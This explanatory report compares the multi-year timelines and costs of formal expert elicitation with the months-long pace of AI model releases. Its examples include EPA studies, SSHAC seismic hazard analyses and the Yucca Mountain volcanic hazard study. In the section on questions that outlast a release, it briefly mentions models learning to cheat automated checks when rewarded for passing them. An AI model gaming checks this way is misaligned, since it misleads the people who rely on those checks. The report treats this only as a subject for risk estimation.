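# The cost and duration of formal expert elicitation and the pace of AI model releases

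## What formal expert elicitation is, and why its duration matters for AI

Formal expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining probabilities from selected experts about quantities that nobody can measure directly. It grew out of decision theory in the 1950s. Government agencies use it when they have to make a decision before the data exist, for example to estimate how often strong earthquakes will shake a nuclear plant or how many deaths a given level of air pollution causes. The procedure produces probability distributions for the quantity and a written record of the experts' reasons for them.

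Researchers have started to put questions about AI risk to experts in the same way, because there is little data on how much a new model increases, for example, the danger of a biological attack. The most rigorous elicitations, at the upper levels of the US process for seismic hazard studies (SSHAC), took two to four years. Leading AI developers release new models every few months, so a study of today's models may describe systems that hardly anyone still uses by the time it is finished.

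### The steps of an elicitation

Avoided deaths, for example, make up most of the benefit that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculates for clean air rules, but EPA (2004) conceded in a memo that it often lacked the conclusive data needed to put bounds on such estimates. The National Research Council had suggested asking experts, so the agency ran an elicitation on how mortality responds to fine particles in the air. EPA's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) later set out the usual steps of an elicitation.

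The organizers start by defining the quantity, which takes care. Decision analysts use a "clairvoyant test", which requires that someone who knew everything could answer with a number without asking what the question means. "How harmful is soot?" fails this test, while "By what percentage would yearly deaths among US adults fall if the average concentration of fine particles dropped permanently by one microgram per cubic meter?" comes much closer, though the experts would still need to know whether to hold other pollutants constant.

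Next the organizers try to choose experts who together hold the range of technically legitimate views and who have no stake in the result. This can be hard in a small field, because anyone who takes part cannot act as a peer reviewer afterwards. The experts receive a briefing book and often some training in probability. Training helps because when people give a range they are 90% sure of, they tend to make it too narrow, and a few practice questions can show them this. In the interview that follows, each expert typically gives a low, a middle and a high value (the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles) and explains the reasoning. The interviewer checks that the numbers are consistent and that they reflect what the expert believes.

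Organizers can combine the experts' answers, most simply by averaging their distributions with equal weight. Some prefer performance weighting, which gives more weight to experts who did well on calibration questions, meaning test questions whose true answers the organizers know or soon will. EPA's task force treated combination as optional, but documentation and peer review as part of every elicitation. There is a decent case for not combining answers when experts disagree because they hold different theories, since the average can be a number that neither camp believes.

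### What an ordinary elicitation costs

In *Challenges for Policy Makers and Practitioners*, a talk on EPA's experience, EPA scientist Hetes said that most well-conducted elicitations cost over $100,000 and take over a year to design and carry out. Hetes was giving personal views, but the white paper supports them. EPA reported that its own elicitations had cost between $200,000 and $2 million, and that a rigorous one could take several years.

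The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because Hetes co-chaired the task force and co-led the chapter that contains those figures. Still, the task force also cited outside estimates of $100,000 to $1 million for face-to-face elicitations, which is much the same range. Guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, also allows for an elicitation to take months or years. All the dollar figures are from 2011 or earlier, so today's prices would be higher.

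Preparation probably takes longer than the interviews. The task force's timetable allows 6 to 10 months to define and break down the problem and work out what expertise it needs, 3 to 5 months for contracting, and 2 to 5 months to recruit, vet and select the experts. If none of these steps overlapped, 11 to 20 months would pass before the first expert gave an estimate. This is an upper range, because some steps can run in parallel. Much of the preparation is also administrative, and a sponsor that already had a contractor, a protocol and a list of willing experts could skip a good part of it without affecting the quality of the judgments.

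Other savings do affect quality. The task force thought it would generally be a mistake to save time by dropping the steps that control for bias, because those steps are the main advantage of formal elicitation over cheaper methods. Hanea, Hemming and Nane, in *Uncertainty quantification with experts*, make the broader point that the design choices that determine how much time and effort an elicitation takes also affect the quality of the data, how defensible the results are and whether people accept them.

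### How fast the models change

Comparing these durations with the pace of AI releases requires deciding what counts as a release. The table below lists the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since August 2025, including both the Opus and Fable lines for Anthropic. It leaves out smaller and cheaper versions, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, which *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) places between OpenAI's two autumn flagships.

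| Developer | Flagship releases | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (Aug 7, 2025), GPT-5.1 (Nov 13), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11), GPT-5.3 Codex (Feb 5, 2026), GPT-5.4 (Mar 5), GPT-5.5 (Apr 23), GPT-5.6 Sol (Jul 9), GPT-6 Astra (Sep 3), GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov 17) | 98, 28, 56, 28, 49, 77, 56, 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 (Aug 5, 2025), Opus 4.5 (Nov 24), Opus 4.6 (Feb 5, 2026), Opus 4.7 (Apr 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 (Jun 9), Opus 5 (Jul 24), Fable 5.2 (Nov 9) | 111, 73, 70, 42, 12, 45, 108 |
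| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 18, 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 19, 2026), Gemini 4 Carbon (Nov 10) | 93, 264 |

The dates up to August 2026 come from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's autumn dates come from *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic's come from *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and Google's from *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

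The median of the 17 gaps is 70 days, which is probably a slight overestimate. Epoch added two more Anthropic models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, to its records between September and mid-November. They would break up the last Anthropic gap, and without that gap the median is 63 days. Google's 264-day gap also leaves out a series of mid-sized models, one of which, Gemini 3.7 Flash, outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro in August. Counting capability records instead gives a similar result. Epoch lists 13 models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, with a median of 52 days between records. Across the three developers, a new flagship arrived every 25 days on average.

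The number of releases matters because the models differ in capability. Epoch measures the difference with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for testing AI models). GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best available score rose by 6 points a year before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and has risen by 14 points a year since. At the latter rate, a gap of 70 days corresponds to 2.7 points.

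The next table applies these rates to three study lengths: 48 months, as in the longest seismic studies for nuclear sites; 8 months, as in a quick update for one Californian plant; and 1 month, the cycle of a current panel of AI forecasters. It assumes that the recent pace continues.

| Length of study | Flagships from one developer | Flagships from all three | Rise in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
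| 48 months | 21 | 59 | 56 points |
| 8 months | 3.5 | 10 | 9 points |
| 1 month | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1 point |

A four-year study would therefore span more than twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. An eight-month study that began when OpenAI released GPT-5 would have finished around the release of GPT-5.5, which scores almost 9 points higher. Even the preparatory work in EPA's timetable would take 11 to 20 months, long enough for a single developer to release roughly five to nine flagship models.

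The pace may be picking up. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, which was 5 points above the previous record and higher than the roughly 168 expected from the trend. They caution that this is one data point.

However, a single release often changes less than people might expect from its name. Epoch's 90% range for one model's score is typically about six points wide, so two consecutive flagships can be hard to tell apart. Bogaart and colleagues put the chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72%. A study may therefore lose very little by being one release out of date, but after ten releases it describes models that differ substantially from the current ones.

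### Which questions outlast a release

The harm from delay also depends on what the organizers asked. Suppose they asked how likely a novice is to complete a particular cyberattack with GPT-6 Astra's help. OpenAI released that model's successor after 75 days, and from then on the answer was mostly of historical interest.

A question about a class of models can last longer. An example is "If a model solves at least half the tasks in this test, how much does it raise a novice's chance of success?" The experts' answer stays usable when new models arrive, because anyone can run the test on a new model to see whether the answer applies. Questions about a training method can last too. If experts estimate how often models learn to cheat when developers reward them for passing automated checks, the estimate is relevant to every model trained that way.

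Conditional questions also go stale, but more slowly. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 was a change of method, and an expert who had projected the earlier rate of 6 points a year would have been too low by more than half. Models with the same score can also have different abilities. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167. Organizers who tie a question about cyberattacks to the general index may therefore flag the wrong model as the dangerous one.

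High scores also may not carry over to real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's office, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. For a given question, the rate that matters is how quickly the particular risk changes, and this may not match the rapid change in models that the index shows.

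### An illustration: delay against error

A small calculation shows how the trade-off works. The numbers in it are invented.

Suppose the true value of some quantity drifts as a random walk, so that each month adds an unpredictable change with variance s². A study estimates the value as it stood at the data cut-off, the date after which new evidence no longer enters, and its error at that moment has variance e². The organizers publish D months after the cut-off, and people then use the result for L months. When the result has been in use for t months, the truth has been drifting for D + t months, so the expected squared error is e² + s²(D + t). Averaged over the whole period of use, this comes to

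e² + s²(D + L/2).

The next example compares a full study with a quick panel. The full study has e² = 0.1, appears 36 months after its cut-off and stays in use for ten years (L = 120). The panel is four times as noisy, with e² = 0.4, but it appears after one month and is replaced by a new round after six months of use. The full study's average error is 0.1 + 96s² and the panel's is 0.4 + 4s². The two are equal when 92s² = 0.3, which gives s² of about 0.0033.

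If the quantity is the natural logarithm of a risk, a monthly variance of 0.0033 means that the risk typically rises or falls by about a fifth over a year. The drift is presumably far smaller for earthquake hazard, where the ground hardly changes and only knowledge does. At s² = 0.001, the full study is clearly more accurate, with an average error of 0.20 against the panel's 0.40. At s² = 0.01, which means a typical yearly change of about 40%, the panel is more accurate, with an average error of 0.44 against the study's 1.06. It seems quite plausible that some AI risks change that fast, but nobody has measured s² for any of them.

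The full study's disadvantage comes more from its long use than from its slow production. Of the 96 months in the formula, 60 come from the ten years the study stays in use. If the sponsor replaced the study after two years, the break-even point would roughly double, to 0.0068, but replacing it that often costs money. The panel also costs money, because it needs 20 rounds to cover ten years. At $100,000 a round, that would be $2 million, the top of EPA's range for a single elicitation.

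The random walk is a simplification. AI capability has been rising along a fairly steady trend, and experts who know the trend can allow for it, so s² should represent only departures from it. These may come in jumps, as with reasoning models, and then the average does not show the long periods with little departure from the trend or the few sudden failures.

Three more years of work would also be unlikely to bring e² down to 0.1 for a question about AI. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* distinguishes topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. In the second case, a longer study mostly produces better documentation.

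The formula leaves out biases that the experts share. If every member of a panel works in the same few laboratories or has read the same alarming (or reassuring) papers, they will err in the same direction, and enlarging the panel or convening it more often won't average out their errors. A slow study has at least some chance of catching shared biases through outside reviewers and workshops where experts have to defend their reasoning to people who disagree.

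The formula also omits the value of having a record that outsiders can audit and of being accepted by a regulator. EPA's task force noted that an elicitation designed for internal purposes, such as setting research priorities, may be unfit to support a regulation, which requires higher-quality information. A regulator who expects a court challenge could reasonably prefer an older, better documented estimate even when a newer one is probably more accurate.

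## Where the years and the money go in high-level seismic hazard studies

In the 1980s, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US power industry, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory each ran a large study to estimate the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear plants in the eastern United States. The Livermore study covered 69 sites. Their estimates differed, and both studies relied heavily on experts because data on strong earthquakes in that region are scarce. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and EPRI then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how such studies should use expert judgment. The committee took four years to write its guidelines, which came out in 1997.

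Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, report that the committee traced the conflict to differences in how the studies had questioned their experts and combined their answers. The committee's remedy was to give all the experts the same data and have them challenge each other's models before making their final judgments.

A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) calculates how likely the ground at a site is to shake harder than a given level within a given period. It needs a source model, which describes where earthquakes occur, how often and how large they are, and a ground-motion model, which describes how strongly each earthquake would shake the site. Designers of nuclear plants usually want to know the level of shaking that has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being exceeded in any one year.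 The historical record is far too short to show this directly, so experts have to choose between models that fit the limited data about equally well.

### The four levels

A sponsor can choose among four levels of effort. The table is based on NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*. "Topic" means either the source model or the ground-motion model.

| Level | Who builds the models | Contact with outside experts | Workshops | Reviewers |
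|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A team of about two | Little or none | None | About two |
| 2 | A small team, sometimes one per topic | Individual calls, meetings or emails | None required | Two or more |
| 3 | A team of five or more for each topic | Presentations and debates at workshops | At least three | Four to seven |
| 4 | Five to ten experts for each topic, or four to six small teams, who each build their own model | Presentations and debates at workshops | At least three | Four to seven |

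At Level 3, the team for each topic agrees on a single model. At Level 4, a facilitator works with each expert separately and then combines their models, normally with equal weights. The extra effort addresses the worry that a different Level 3 team might have produced a different model. However, the NRC treats the two levels as giving a regulator the same assurance, and most recent studies for nuclear plants have used Level 3.

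NRC's 2012 *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* puts the important difference in complexity, cost and schedule between Levels 2 and 3. The original guidelines had given the impression that the biggest step was from Level 3 to Level 4, but experience showed otherwise. A Level 2 team with a question about a fault can phone the person who mapped it, whereas a Level 3 team has to bring 25 to 50 people together for several days on at least three occasions, find dates that suit them all and sign a contract with each paid participant. Sponsors who can't afford this may add a workshop or a larger team to a Level 2 study, which provides some of the extra assurance for part of the extra cost.

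### What the meetings and the reviewers are for

SSHAC studies at every level aim to capture what the NRC calls the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is how far the distribution extends. A model can fail because its best estimate is wrong or because its range is too narrow, as experts' ranges often are.

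The guidelines divide experts by role. Resource experts present data without arguing for an interpretation. Proponent experts argue for a particular model, usually their own. Evaluator experts have to set aside their loyalty to their own models and judge all the models, including those they have spent years arguing against. Hanks and colleagues remark that quite a few earth scientists made their names on the basis that "I am right, and you are wrong", and that such people do well as proponents but often fail as evaluators.

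The interaction should also counter some common biases. An evaluator who favors a familiar model has to give technical reasons for it in front of people who prefer another, and someone whose range is too narrow will hear about results that lie outside it. Conventional elicitation tends to keep experts independent and to treat the task as extracting probabilities they already have in mind. Hanks and colleagues think the difference is big enough that nobody should call the SSHAC process "expert elicitation." This is partly a dispute about words, but the difference affects the schedule because experts who interact can't each answer whenever it suits them, as independent experts can.

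Participatory peer review means that independent reviewers follow the work from the start. They attend the workshops and send written comments after each one, and the team leaders answer in writing. If the reviewers discovered only in the finished study that the team had overlooked an important dataset, the team might have to repeat nearly everything. The 2018 guidelines therefore require this kind of review even at Level 1, where reviewers had typically come in late. The reviewers take no part in the estimates. At the end, they write a closure letter on whether the team followed the process, justified its models and documented them adequately.

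This protects better against omissions than against beliefs that a whole field shares. The NRC acknowledges that the specialist communities are small and that reviewers will probably know members of the team, or even be working with them on something else.

### A Level 3 study, step by step

The project manager and the lead integrator, who is responsible for the technical work as a whole, begin with a project plan that sets out the purpose, participants, schedule and results the sponsor needs. Mistakes in the plan can be expensive. If engineers discover after the study that they need the hazard at a much lower annual probability than the plan specified, they can't just extend the hazard curve, because rarer shaking may require different models.

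After recruiting the participants, the teams assemble a database of published papers, maps, earthquake catalogs and unpublished reports. They may also commission new fieldwork, such as drilling boreholes or dating old fault movements, if it could reduce an important uncertainty in time to be useful.

At the first workshop, participants identify the issues that affect the hazard most and the data relevant to them. The organizers can run exploratory calculations beforehand to keep the discussion on those issues rather than on whatever the experts find most interesting. At the second workshop, proponents of rival models present and defend them while the evaluators ask questions.

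The teams then build preliminary models in working meetings. They usually express their uncertainty as a logic tree, which branches wherever there is more than one defensible model or parameter value. Each branch has a weight, and the weights at each branching point add up to one. Every path through the tree yields its own estimate of the hazard, and the weight of the path is the product of the weights along it. If path i has weight wᵢ and gives an annual probability Hᵢ(a) that shaking exceeds level a, the mean hazard is

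H(a) = Σ wᵢHᵢ(a).

The spread of the individual curves around this mean shows how uncertain the experts are. The number of paths grows quickly with the number of branching points. Twenty points with ten branches each give 10²⁰ paths, and Hanks and colleagues mention past studies with about that many.

A hazard analyst runs the preliminary models to find out which branches matter. At the third workshop, the teams present the models and these results. The reviewers, who so far have mostly observed, can question the teams directly. The teams revise their models, brief the reviewers on the final versions, and then write the report while the analyst makes the final calculations. The reviewers comment on the draft, the teams respond to each comment and revise, and the reviewers issue their letter.

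### What takes calendar time and what takes labor

A Level 3 team spends roughly five to eight working weeks in formal meetings, based on NRC's figures. Workshops and working meetings typically last three to five days each, so three workshops and four working meetings take 21 to 35 days. A three-day briefing for the reviewers would bring the total to 24 to 38 days. A four-year study has roughly 1,000 working days, so the formal meetings would take up only 2% to 4% of the time.

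Most of the labor is done between meetings. The teams collect and check the data, build the models and write documentation that justifies every branch and weight and explains why they left out other models. At Level 4, each expert or expert team writes this documentation for its own model. The facilitator also spends two or three days with each expert in every round of working meetings, so a round with seven experts takes 14 to 21 days, compared with three to five for a Level 3 team that meets as a group.

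Other steps mostly take calendar time. Contracts have to be processed, the experts have to find dates when they are all free, and drilling crews need a season in the field. When the volcanic hazard study for Yucca Mountain, the planned nuclear waste repository in Nevada, was repeated, the experts stopped work for a year to allow for drilling. Large logic trees can also cause delays because they may take the hazard analyst a long time to run. For the Yucca Mountain earthquake study, analysts later developed a simplified model that cut calculation times by a factor of about 100, but the experts who had built the original never reviewed it.

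Some of the labor is avoidable. Julian Bommer, a ground-motion specialist and an expert on a Level 4 study, told a 2008 workshop organized by Hanks and colleagues that results on what mattered to the hazard had come late, after his panel had spent "disproportionate amounts of time on secondary issues".

### How long the studies took and what they cost

The durations in the next table come from Hanks and colleagues. The Hanford date and the publication year of the central and eastern US model come from the NRC.

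| Study | Level | Scope | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain earthquake study (1998) | 4 | Sources and ground motion for one site; six source teams of three and seven ground-motion experts | Four years |
| PEGASOS, Switzerland (2004) | 4 | Sources, ground motion and local soil effects for four nuclear plants; source results reached the ground-motion experts late and caused delay | Four years |
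| EPRI ground-motion study (2004) | 3 | Ground motion only, for eastern North America; a core team of three | Four years |
| Central and eastern US source model | 3 | Sources only, for all of the US east of the Rocky Mountains | Planned for September 2008 to September 2010; published in 2012 |
| Hanford, Washington State | 3 | Sources and ground motion for existing nuclear facilities | Completed in 2014; NRC's list of studies gives no start date |

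The EPRI study took as long as the two Level 4 studies, even though it covered only half of a hazard study and had a core team of three. EPRI had chosen Level 3 to avoid the high cost of Level 4. But this was the first study at Level 3, and the organizers were not sure what the level required. They held several extra workshops to present the team's models to the proponents for review, and the project ended up somewhere between Levels 3 and 4.

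The source model for the central and eastern US benefited from that experience and had a detailed plan, but it still came out at least 15 months after the project was due to end, though publishing the finished report may account for part of the delay. In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the NRC asked all operating US plants to reassess their seismic hazard. New Level 3 studies for two western plants were ready in 2015, about three years later, though some of the work may have started before the request. This small sample suggests that a high-level study takes between two and four years, and that choosing Level 3 over Level 4 doesn't reliably save time.

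NRC compares the costs of the levels qualitatively, without dollar figures. Level 1 is the cheapest and quickest. Level 2 costs somewhat more and takes slightly longer because the team has to talk to outside experts. Level 3 is "significantly greater" than Level 2 in both cost and duration because of the workshops, the larger number of people, the travel and the repeated calculations. Level 4 costs somewhat more than Level 3 because of the separate meetings with each expert, and it takes as long or longer.

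Three workshops of three to five days, with 25 to 50 people at each, add up to between 225 and 750 person-days. At an assumed $1,500 per person per day for fees and travel, this would come to between $340,000 and $1.1 million. The workshops probably cost the project an amount towards the lower end of that range, because some attendees are observers from regulators or other organizations, and the project doesn't pay for them. But this estimate leaves out most of the work, which happens between workshops. A whole high-level study therefore very likely costs more than the $200,000 to $2 million that the US Environmental Protection Agency reported for its elicitations.

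### How much shorter they could be

Hanks and colleagues found that Level 4 studies had proceeded in short, intense bursts separated by long idle periods, when experts could forget a good deal, especially if it was their first study. They recommend leaving less time between workshops, which in their view need not produce a worse result. They also recommend fixing the complete schedule before the project begins and letting the experts help set it so that they commit to the dates. Under their proposal, the organizers would finish the databases, any preliminary hazard models and other essential analyses before the formal process starts.

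Participants in the 2008 workshop had more radical ideas. Kevin Coppersmith, a member of the original committee and a coauthor of the review, suggested Level 4 studies of less than a year, with data collection and pilot calculations done before the experts join. The seismologist Walter Arabasz imagined something closer to a camp, where experts would concentrate on the sources without interruption, but he also wanted their opinions to have time to mature.

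The following schedule is a rough guess at what these changes could achieve if the study needs no long fieldwork, the sponsor already has a contractor and the experts keep their dates free.

| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Plan, contracts, database and pilot calculations | 4–6 |
| First workshop to third workshop | 4–6 |
| Final models, briefing and final calculations | 2 |
| Report, review and revision | 3–4 |
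| Total | 13–18 |

The experts' part, from the first workshop onwards, would take 9 to 12 months, roughly what Coppersmith had in mind. The total would be about two thirds shorter than four years. Going much below a year seems difficult without dropping a workshop or a round of review, because the models must be built before anyone can criticize them and the report must be written before the reviewers can approve it.

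For AI, 13 to 18 months would still be slow, since a single developer would release six to eight flagship models in that time.

However, the results would be less out of date than this suggests, because the teams keep adding to the database until about the third workshop. On the schedule above, evidence that appeared during the first eight to twelve months could still go in, and five or six months would pass between that cut-off and the final report. But the organizers can't easily change the question halfway through, since the plan fixes it at the start, and newer evidence doesn't help much if the question is about an AI model that has been replaced.

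Shortening a study also carries risks, even though some of its time is idle. The ground-motion specialist Kenneth Campbell warned that short deadlines can force the facilitator to make decisions alone, without enough time for feedback, possibly harming the project. Norman Abrahamson, a coauthor of the review, pointed out that the more the facilitator prepares in advance, the more the experts will anchor on it, staying too close to the first numbers they see. Abrahamson also noted that experts may change their models until the very end, and that a significant late change calls for another meeting, which a tight schedule has no room for.

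Some of these objections are stronger than others. Holding three workshops closer together is less convenient for the experts, but it probably helps them remember the material. Giving them a nearly finished model is much riskier, because it could narrow the range of views that the study is supposed to capture. Showing early results only as relative contributions, as NRC's guidelines suggest, would reduce this risk because the experts would not see hazard values that might become anchors.

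Hanks and colleagues advise against making experts document their interim estimates and explain every later change. They argue that this wastes time and makes people reluctant to revise estimates they have defended in writing, so dropping the requirement may also improve the judgments.

### One regional model for many sites

A sponsor with several sites can also spread the cost. In what NRC calls a phased regional study, experts build a general source or ground-motion model for a large area at Level 3 or 4. A smaller study, which can often be at Level 2, then adds details for each site, such as nearby faults or ground conditions. The central and eastern US source model is one such regional model, and nuclear plants across the eastern half of the country use it. An integrated regional study instead assesses a known set of sites together from the start. It takes longer at first, but its results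 are ready to use at every site.

The savings depend on how much work is left for each site. Suppose a full study for one site costs S, the regional model costs R and each refinement costs r. The regional approach is cheaper for N sites if R + Nr is less than NS, which means that

N > R / (S − r).

In an invented example, the regional model costs three times as much as a full study of one site, and refining it for each site costs a quarter as much as a full study. The two approaches then cost the same for four sites, and the regional one is cheaper for five or more. For the 69 sites in the Livermore study, it would cost about as much as 20 full studies. If every site needed its own Level 3 study anyway, each refinement would cost nearly as much as a full study, and most of the savings would disappear. NRC warns that sponsors with several sites can face this problem.

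Regional models also reduce the demand for experts, who may be scarcer than money. Hanks and colleagues counted several dozen people in the US who knew ground motion well but only five or six acknowledged leaders, and the same few had appeared in one high-level study after another for 20 years or more. They can't serve on dozens of panels at once. A shared model makes the results more consistent from site to site, which speeds up the regulator's review.

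An AI version might be a thorough study of a class of models, with a short refinement for each new release. Anyone can see on a map that a plant site in Ohio lies within the area the source model covers, but it is much harder to tell whether a new AI model still belongs to the class the experts considered, particularly if its developer has changed the training method.

### No test of whether it worked

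The guidelines contain no measure of whether a study has captured the range of expert views, and Hanks and colleagues concede that 12 years of practice did little to produce one. Part of the difficulty was that a study was originally meant to represent what the whole technical community would think if all its members had seen the study's data and taken part in its discussions, and no such community ever exists. In 2012 NRC restated the goal in terms of defensible interpretations, partly to stop people from treating the process as an opinion poll, but the new goal did not provide a test either.

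The most direct check would be to repeat a study with different experts and perhaps different facilitators, but as of 2009 nobody had done so. Hanks and colleagues write that a team can prove to a regulator only that it followed a structured and documented process that made it consider other people's views. They are still convinced that high-level studies give the best available estimates. They know these studies better than almost anyone, but they are not neutral, because two of the five authors, Coppersmith and David Boore, sat on the committee that designed the process.

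NRC argues that there can be no quantitative test, because if there were one, nobody would need the study. This conclusion seems hasty. Nobody can look up the true hazard at a site, but organizers could ask the evaluators calibration questions about, for example, earthquake recordings they have not seen, and check whether their ranges are wide enough. Coppersmith considered scoring experts irrelevant to the SSHAC process, presumably because evaluators are supposed to represent the technical community and not their personal opinions. But a range meant to represent a community can also be too narrow, and such a test could reveal this.

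Without such evidence, nobody can say how much accuracy a sponsor would lose by finishing in 15 months instead of 48, or by holding two workshops instead of three. The conflict between the EPRI and Livermore studies is good evidence that the procedure affects the results, but it doesn't show how extensive the procedure needs to be.

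## The Yucca Mountain volcanic hazard study and its four-year repeat

The US Department of Energy (DOE) planned to put highly radioactive waste in tunnels about 300 meters below Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It paid for two expert studies of the danger from volcanoes there, one completed in 1996 and one in 2008. Six experts took part in both studies, which addressed much the same question, so comparing them gives some idea of what a repeat involves and how much it changes the answer.

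The volcanoes in the area are small and seldom erupt. *Evaluating Igneous Activity at Yucca Mountain* (Hinze, Marsh and colleagues, 2008) describes one that erupted 80,000 years ago, about 20 kilometers south of the site. The main worry was that a dike, a sheet of magma that rises through a crack in the rock, could cut through the tunnels. DOE asked the experts for the annual probability of this over the next 10,000 years. A separate safety calculation covered what a dike would do to the waste.

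### The 1996 study

For *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996), the study team asked 22 earth scientists to nominate panel members, received more than 70 names and invited 17 people. Ten accepted, three declined because of possible conflicts of interest, and four were too busy. The study used the Level 4 procedure, with four workshops, two field trips and a two-day interview with each expert.

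The organizers told candidates to expect about 25 days of work, and many spent significantly more. At the $1,500 a day assumed earlier for workshop participants, 250 expert-days would cost $375,000. That figure excludes the organizers, the visiting specialists and the fieldwork.

Coppersmith and Perman put the study's length at approximately 18 months, while Hanks and colleagues, in the 2009 review that Coppersmith coauthored, put it at three years. The shorter figure is probably better for the study itself because it was reported at the time, and the longer one may include preparation. Eighteen months would be remarkably quick for a Level 4 study, but DOE had been studying the region's volcanoes since 1979, so the experts did not have to wait for data.

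Each expert built a model of where and how often new volcanic events would occur, and how long their dikes would be and in which direction they would run. The analysts then divided the region into squares one kilometer wide. If λᵢ is the yearly rate of new events in square i, and pᵢ is the probability that a dike from an event there reaches the repository, the yearly frequency of a hit is

F = Σ λᵢpᵢ.

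For numbers this small, the frequency is practically the same as the probability. The analysts repeated the calculation for every path through each expert's logic tree and combined the ten resulting distributions with equal weights.

*Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* gives a mean probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or about 1 in 67 million, that a volcanic event will hit the repository. Over 10,000 years, the probability is about 1 in 6,700. Later documents give the 1996 result as 1.6 or 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, possibly because engineers had since changed the repository's layout, and a larger repository is more likely to be hit.

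The 90% range ran from 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 4.9 × 10⁻⁸, a factor of about 90. The experts' individual means differed by a factor of about 20. Wendell Duffield of the US Geological Survey (USGS) had the lowest mean, 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, after giving most weight to recent eruptions and expecting future ones mostly in Crater Flat, a basin west of the mountain. George Thompson of Stanford University had the highest, 3.3 × 10⁻⁸.

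Even so, differences between experts made up only about a third of the total variance. The rest came from uncertainty within each expert's model, and the largest source of that was the difficulty of estimating a rate from a handful of past eruptions.

To estimate what a repeat with other experts would find, Coppersmith and Perman simulated 1,000 new panels by drawing ten names at random from the original ten, allowing names to recur. The results were stable. The mean also varied relatively little among subsets of more than five of the original experts, which suggests that a smaller panel would have done nearly as well. They concluded that repeating the process should not change the result significantly. But the simulation only accounts for chance in who sits on the panel. It assumes that the ten were typical of their field, and it can't account for data that none of them had seen.

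### A cheap test before a repeat

Three years later, in 1999, the USGS completed a survey that measured the magnetic field from the air. Such a survey can detect basalt, the rock that these volcanoes produce, even under sediment. *Reducing Uncertainty in the Hazard of Volcanic Disruption* (Perry, Cogbill and Oliver, 2004) reports that as many as 20 magnetic anomalies near Yucca Mountain might be buried volcanoes. If so, eruptions had been more frequent than the experts thought.

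The existing models offered a cheap way to find out whether this mattered. Analysts could add the suspected volcanoes to the 1996 models and recalculate the hazard without calling a single meeting. Perry and colleagues give the results of two such tests:

| Assumption | Effect on the mean | Approximate new mean |
|---|---|---|
| All the known anomalies are volcanoes | Up about 40% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Other, undetected volcanoes lie in the basin east of the mountain | Up about tenfold | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

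The 40% rise was small compared with a 90-fold range, partly because several experts had already allowed for hidden volcanoes. George Walker of the University of Hawaii, for example, had considered up to four times as many hidden events as observed ones. The tenfold rise, by contrast, would have taken the mean to three times the top of the 1996 range. The known volcanoes of the past few million years lay mostly west and south of the site, so young volcanoes to the east would presumably have put the repository in the middle of an active area instead of at its edge.

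DOE sent NRC a sensitivity study in 2002 that showed only a modest rise in the hazard. The NRC staff replied that the study wasn't an adequate basis for judging the new data. This seems fair, because it could show how much buried volcanoes would raise the hazard but not whether there were any. Suppose there was a 10% chance (an invented figure) of undetected volcanoes to the east, which would raise the hazard tenfold. The expected hazard would then have been 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times the 1996 mean, enough to justify some drilling to find out whether they existed.

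### Drilling while the experts waited

In November 2003 DOE promised NRC a new aeromagnetic survey, drilling and an update of the expert study, with final documents due in early fiscal 2006, which began in October 2005. NRC had not yet issued formal rules on when new data warrant an update, so the two agencies settled this case by letter.

A helicopter flew the survey at a height of 30 meters, along lines 60 meters apart, and covered 865 square kilometers. It found 33 anomalies that could be either buried volcanoes or broken blocks of older volcanic rock. DOE couldn't drill them all. According to *Updating an Expert Elicitation in the Light of New Data*, DOE planned ten holes and used the sensitivity tests again, this time to choose sites by how much each could change the hazard estimate.

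The experts began work with a workshop in October 2004, before any of this drilling, and held two more in February and August 2005. They did not meet again until a field trip in May 2006. The drilling crews had been due to start in late 2004 but started in mid-2005 and finished in February 2006. The dating and chemical analysis of the rocks took until May 2007, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Status of Key Technical Issue (KTI) Agreement Igneous Activity (IA) 1.02* (2008).

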